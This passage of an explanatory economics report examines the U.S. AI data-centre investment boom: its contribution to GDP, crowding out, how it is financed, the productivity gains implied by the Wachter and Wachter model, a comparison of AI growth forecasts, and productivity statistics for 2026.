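Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, said the United States would "basically be in a recession" without data centres, according to Columbia Business School. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports a similar finding from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics. Both claims come from subtracting AI spending while holding everything else fixed, but without the boom, other projects would have used some of the same builders, electricians and savings.

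There is some evidence of such crowding out. Baker notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that companies in several regions can't find construction workers. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames competition from data centres, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates. The two explanations overlap if AI borrowing has pushed up interest rates, as many analysts believe, though Baker is not convinced.

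Baker thinks rising share prices, driven largely by AI, have also encouraged people to spend more. No AI category includes this extra spending. If investors lost confidence in AI, both investment and household spending could fall, and GDP could drop by more than we would expect from the import-adjusted figures.

### Whether the money will run out

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects American companies to complete 183 GW of planned data centres by 2032 and another 118 GW afterwards. He puts the cost at $41 billion per gigawatt and total investment at about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year on average. That is a larger share of the economy than the canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms took.

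If companies imported all the IT equipment, which is two thirds of the cost, only about 1.2% of GDP a year would count as American output during construction.

The schedule looks optimistic. At full load, 183 GW would use 1,600 TWh a year, more than a third of what the United States generated in 2024. The 183 GW is also nearly twice the 100 GW that Ostrovsky thinks American AI could need by 2030.

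Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres with the money their businesses made. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026 the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest had $62 billion left after capital expenditure in the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

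The companies are therefore turning to outside money. Fortune (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the world will invest nearly $3 trillion in AI infrastructure through 2028, and that companies will have to raise about half of it externally. For example, Meta will pay 20% of the cost of two campuses in Louisiana and Texas and rent them once they open. Fitzgerald puts the total cost at $41 billion, so other investors will provide about $33 billion.

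Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these deals move risk around without removing it. Lenders may wait many years for repayment, but the chips can become obsolete much sooner. Repayment also depends on a few tenants, and much of the debt doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. If one large tenant stopped paying, lenders could be left with specialised buildings and ageing chips, and might refuse to fund the next campus.

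How much lenders will provide depends on how much AI earns. If investors want a 10% return, the one-gigawatt campus in the earlier electricity example has to earn about $9.4 billion a year to cover its construction and electricity. At that rate, 183 GW would have to earn $1.7 trillion a year, not counting the cost of staff and research. This is about 3% of what the world's workers earn, so AI could pay for the build-out without transforming the economy. But it would need far more paying customers than it has now, and it would need them soon enough to satisfy lenders.

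So far, equipment and buildings seem scarcer than money. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plans and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to computing growth at the leading AI companies. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judges the risks to the financial system moderate, but says the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings. Finance could tighten much faster than chip supply, because investors can change their minds in a week.

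### What the spending implies about expected growth

GATE used assumptions about AI to calculate that investors should have spent about 65 times as much in 2025 as the five companies did. Wachter and Wachter instead start with actual spending and ask how productive AI would have to become to justify it.

Their main assumption is that companies invest rationally. A company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. In the model, the AI sector's output is

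productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3).

With this formula, doubling productivity doubles the amount of capital worth owning. So if companies want 2.7 times as much capital as before, they must expect productivity to be 2.7 times as high.

The calculation starts from 2022, when the five companies invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace equipment that wore out, at 25% of the stock a year, so the stock was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will have spent $2,452 billion, counting forecasts. If productivity rises x-fold, then

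2,452 ÷ 620 = 0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x.

On the right, 0.25 is the spending to replace the old equipment that wears out in the first year, x − 1 the spending to expand the stock, and the last term the spending to replace equipment over the following three years. The solution is x = 2.7. More than half of the money goes to replacement because AI equipment wears out so fast.

AI is only about 3% of the economy at the start, so this increase raises total output by just 5%. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter add two possible further booms, in 2029 and 2030. Each has a 50% chance of happening and would multiply AI productivity by another 2.7:

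| Further booms | Probability | Added output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the highest figure, 58% over seven years, is less than 7% a year, well short of explosive growth. Only the 5% comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they assumed that later booms would be the same size as the first. The range of 5% to 58% therefore mostly reflects an assumption about future breakthroughs, though they compare their results with industry forecasts that are often more ambitious.

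For the years after 2030, the model uses share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of share prices. If investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, dividends have to grow by roughly 7% a year to provide the rest, and the model uses this as the AI sector's long-run growth rate. This step is shaky because American companies also return a lot of money by buying back their own shares, and the index contains many businesses that have little to do with AI.

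### If the companies are wrong

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom could be a bubble. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed, and a calculation like this one would have overestimated future productivity because the companies were too optimistic.

Competition could also cause overbuilding. If five companies each expect to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market needs. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so every company appears to expect a large gain. But overbuilding is still possible, because all five could expect large gains that only one or two of them will achieve.

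The same equation shows how much such errors matter. The last column assumes no further booms:

| Assumption | Rise in AI productivity | Added output |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.7-fold | 5% |
| Spending in 2027 only matches 2026 | 2.4-fold | 4% |
| A third of the investment turns out to be useless | 1.9-fold | 3% |
| Half of the investment turns out to be useless | 1.6-fold | 2% |
| The stock grows year by year as companies spend | 3.5-fold | 8% |

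The last row corrects a simplification that makes the published figure too low. In the model, companies expand all at once in 2024, then pay for three years to replace equipment that wears out. Most of the actual spending comes in 2026 and 2027, so more of the equipment will still be working at the end. Companies may also be investing less than would be profitable, for instance because managers are cautious.

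Shortages, however, mean that some of the extra spending goes to higher prices and doesn't add computing power. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that accept such prices presumably expect to earn a lot from each chip, but the economy gets fewer chips than the dollar figures suggest.

Physical delay matters most for the larger scenarios. With two further booms, companies would want about $12.8 trillion of AI capital, or around 310 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt. Chipmakers could produce about 280 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2030 if AI received half of the world's EUV capacity in 2030, but the IEA's electricity forecast leaves room for only about 84 GW of new AI data centres worldwide. The 58% figure also assumes that capital has fully caught up with both booms, although the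 second would arrive only in 2030. Elsewhere in the paper, Wachter and Wachter give about 40% for this case.

More productive AI would raise output even if companies couldn't expand. In the model, a boom raises AI output 1.9-fold before anyone installs new chips. If physical limits kept the capital stock where it would be without further booms, two booms would raise total output by about 28%. The model also adds AI's output to that of other industries at fixed prices, so weak links never reduce its value. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the 28% would be too high.

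### The main forecasts compared

Some rows in the table are predictions and others show what would happen under particular assumptions, so the numbers are not directly comparable:

| Forecast or model | Effect | Horizon | Chips and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66% higher in total | 10 years | Not included |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points of growth a year | 10 years | Not included |
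| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Output 4% above trend | 2040 | Ordinary capital, with no shortages |
| Jones and Tonetti, Moore's Law Everywhere | Growth of 13% a year | 2040 | Ordinary capital, with no shortages |
| DICE-AI | Growth per person of 2.1–4.1% a year | 2100 | Energy matters only through emissions |
| Wachter and Wachter | Output 5–58% higher | 2030 | Capital adjusts gradually from 2029, with no separate limit on chips or power |
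| GATE, default settings | Growth of 23% a year | 2027 | Buying chips quickly costs more; no grid connections |
| Davidson and colleagues, one simulation | Infinite output in the equations | 6 years | AI improves chips; no factories or grid connections |
| Binder | Industrial output doubles in about 1.2 years | After full automation | Construction takes time, but no limit specific to EUV machines |
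| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" | 2043 | Counts the wafers and power plants needed |

None of the models that produce growth above 10% a year includes a queue for grid connections or a limited supply of EUV machines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't calculate the effect on GDP. No model in the table covers both the factories and the economy in detail, so the table can't show how much physical limits would slow growth.

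### Productivity in 2026

If AI's work were already changing the economy, it should show up in labour productivity, the output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose while hours worked stayed the same.

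A single quarter is poor evidence. The preliminary estimate was 3.6%, so the revision alone was larger than the yearly effect in most of the cautious forecasts. Productivity also tends to rise for a while when demand is strong, because companies get more out of the staff they already have. Growth over longer periods is less dramatic:

| Period | Productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
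| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth over the past year was only slightly above its long-run average. Growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than in the previous business cycle, but 2019 was three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. If AI added 0.7 percentage points over the past year, as Aghion and Bunel's estimate would suggest, productivity would have grown by 1.7% without it. That is plausible, but it is equally plausible that AI added almost nothing.

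Productivity at nonfinancial corporations grew much faster, by 5.0% over the year. But the bureau calculates their output from costs and incomes, so a surge in profits can affect the result. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%, so there is no sign yet in these figures that AI is speeding up the production of physical goods.

Workers' share of output in American business fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Jones and Tonetti's model implies a lower share if machines take over tasks quickly. But profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by almost 19% in a year, and companies can raise profits in many ways that don't involve automation.
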